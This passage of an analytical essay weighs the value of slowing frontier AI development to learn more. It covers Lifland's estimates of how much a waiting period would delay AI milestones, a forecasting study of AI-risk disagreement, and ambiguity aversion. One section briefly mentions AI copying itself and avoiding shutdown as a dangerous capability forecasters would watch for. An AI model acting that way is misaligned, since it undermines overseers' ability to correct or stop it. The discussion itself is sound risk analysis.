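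For C, this dispute is partly about whether two years of research would reach the 82% accuracy needed to change a decision. If it reached only 80%, C would still hold back afterwards. The two years could be worthwhile anyway, as the start of a longer programme or by making the systems safer.

The measures under discussion would also gain much less than a year. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version, which Lifland thinks would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continued it. Delaying one large training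 run by six weeks, while other research continued, would gain only two or three days. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland suspects the last one is slightly too low.

Information is valuable only if it changes what developers do. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he would find this out and then stop. The objection is serious because a fairly small failure to do either can cancel the whole benefit of the information. Suppose B's developer always recognises a sound method but misses a doomed one 40% of the time and deploys it. The average score is then 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 0.40 × 10 = 0, so B would gain nothing from the research.

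### How much people expect to learn by 2030

The sceptics and concerned participants whose estimates Lohn compares took part in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that offers some evidence on how quickly people expect their own estimates to change. In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

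The sceptics and the concerned group spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement.

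The participants also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer, on average, to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

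That figure describes the gap, not how far each group would move. To measure that movement, the institute compared each question with an oracle that could tell participants whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The oracle would remove all their uncertainty, including the part due to chance. For at least half of each group, the best question was at least 5 to 10% as informative as the oracle. Measured by variance, learning how hard alignment is would be 42% as informative to C as an oracle. The comparison is rough because the institute uses its own measures, but these participants seem to have expected to learn much less from any one question by 2030 than C would from learning how hard alignment is.

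If a catastrophe is valued at −10, a sceptic at 0.12% would deploy and a concerned participant at 20% would hold back. Closing the gap by one point, or about 5%, would change neither decision. But the 5% is an average over possible answers, and an unlikely answer could still change someone's estimate a lot. The institute wants to look for events that would cause a large update for one side, even if they are improbable.

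The two groups also wanted different evidence. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment and alignment research, while those that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. A slowdown spent mainly on alignment research might therefore change the minds of people who are already worried but not those of the sceptics.

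Much of the disagreement is about the long run, so questions about 2030 cannot settle it. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% probability to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, fairly close to the sceptics' 30%.

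Two people can disagree widely about the risk even when a single question would settle their disagreement. Suppose both think the risk is 30% if a certain discovery is made and zero if it isn't. If only one of them expects the discovery, their estimates will be far apart until they learn whether it happens. The institute suggests that such a question is unlikely to exist because people would already disagree less if it did, but that doesn't follow. The study shows only that these 22 people didn't find one in two months in 2023.

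An official who can't tell which group to believe would gain more from an answer than either group would. Suppose the official assigns 0.5 credence to each group's final estimate being the true chance. The mean is about 10%, so the official narrowly decides to hold back. Learning which group was right would be worth 0.49, more than C would gain from learning how hard alignment is. But the study gives little reason to expect that answer by 2030.

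### Should unknown odds count against a choice?

So far the analysts have cared only about their average score. Many people also dislike bets whose odds they don't know, even when the average is the same. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known examples in 1961. In one, an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second urn holds 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown mixture. People bet on a colour and win $100 if they draw a ball of that colour. Many prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or black. No credence about the second urn can explain both choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has a probability below 50% in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

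In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth model, which allows for such choices. It uses a second-order distribution but doesn't simply average over it. For each possible chance p, one calculates the average score of an action, U(p). One then applies a curve φ to each of these scores and averages the results:

value of the action = E[φ(U(p))]

If φ is a straight line, this ranks actions by their ordinary average. If φ flattens out as scores rise, bad possibilities count for more than good ones, so a spread of possible averages makes an action less attractive. For example, suppose φ(x) = −e^(−x), a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the second urn is equally likely to be all red or all black. A bet on either colour is then only as good as a known 38% chance of winning.

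Under the model, A, B and C can disagree about a single irrevocable choice. Suppose a catastrophe scores −3, so that deploying has an average score of 0.2 for all three. The table gives each result as the certain score that would be equally good.

| Analyst | Ordinary average | Value with ambiguity aversion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | Deploy |
| B | 0.2 | −1.46 | Hold back |
| C | 0.2 | −0.45 | Hold back |

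This brings back the problem of labels. If C traces all the remaining chance to hidden facts, C's value for deploying falls from −0.45 to B's −1.46, even though C still thinks the catastrophe is just as likely. An ambiguity-averse person could also refuse a bet on a covered coin after accepting the same bet before the toss, which the National Research Council panel considered irrational. A defender of ambiguity aversion can answer that the second-order distribution should include only doubts about odds that lack good evidence, and everyone knows the odds for a fair coin, whether or not it has landed. But then ambiguity aversion depends on the quality of the evidence, as Lohn's ignorance does, and not on whether the fact is already settled.

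Critics have a more general argument that these preferences are irrational, based on another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because red has a known chance of one in three. If both bets also pay out on yellow, many of them switch, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of two in three, while the chance of "red or yellow" is unknown. Yet yellow pays the same whichever bet they choose, so it shouldn't affect the choice. Leonard Savage, who set out the standard axioms for expected utility, called this the sure-thing principle.

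People who switch can end up avoiding free information. Suppose someone has chosen "black or yellow" and then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If they still prefer red to black, they will want to change their bet to red. Doing so amounts to having chosen "red or yellow" from the start, which they had rejected. Someone who foresees this might pay not to be told. For a person who maximises expected utility, free information never has negative value.

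Defenders reply that people can avoid undoing their own choices when news arrives by making a plan and keeping to it. This would be awkward for a government that slowed AI development to learn more, because keeping to the original plan could mean setting aside what it had learned. Defenders also deny that rationality requires a precise probability when the evidence doesn't support one. That reply has some force for AI, where the evidence is thin. Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people stuck to their choices after learning that those choices broke Savage's rules, which suggests that the choices weren't simply mistakes.

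Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour caution either. In the last table, holding back had a known score of 0. Suppose instead that holding back is equally likely to score +2 or −2, depending on unknown facts about rival developers. Its average score is still 0, but the same aversion lowers its value to about −1.32. B would still hold back, but C would now deploy.
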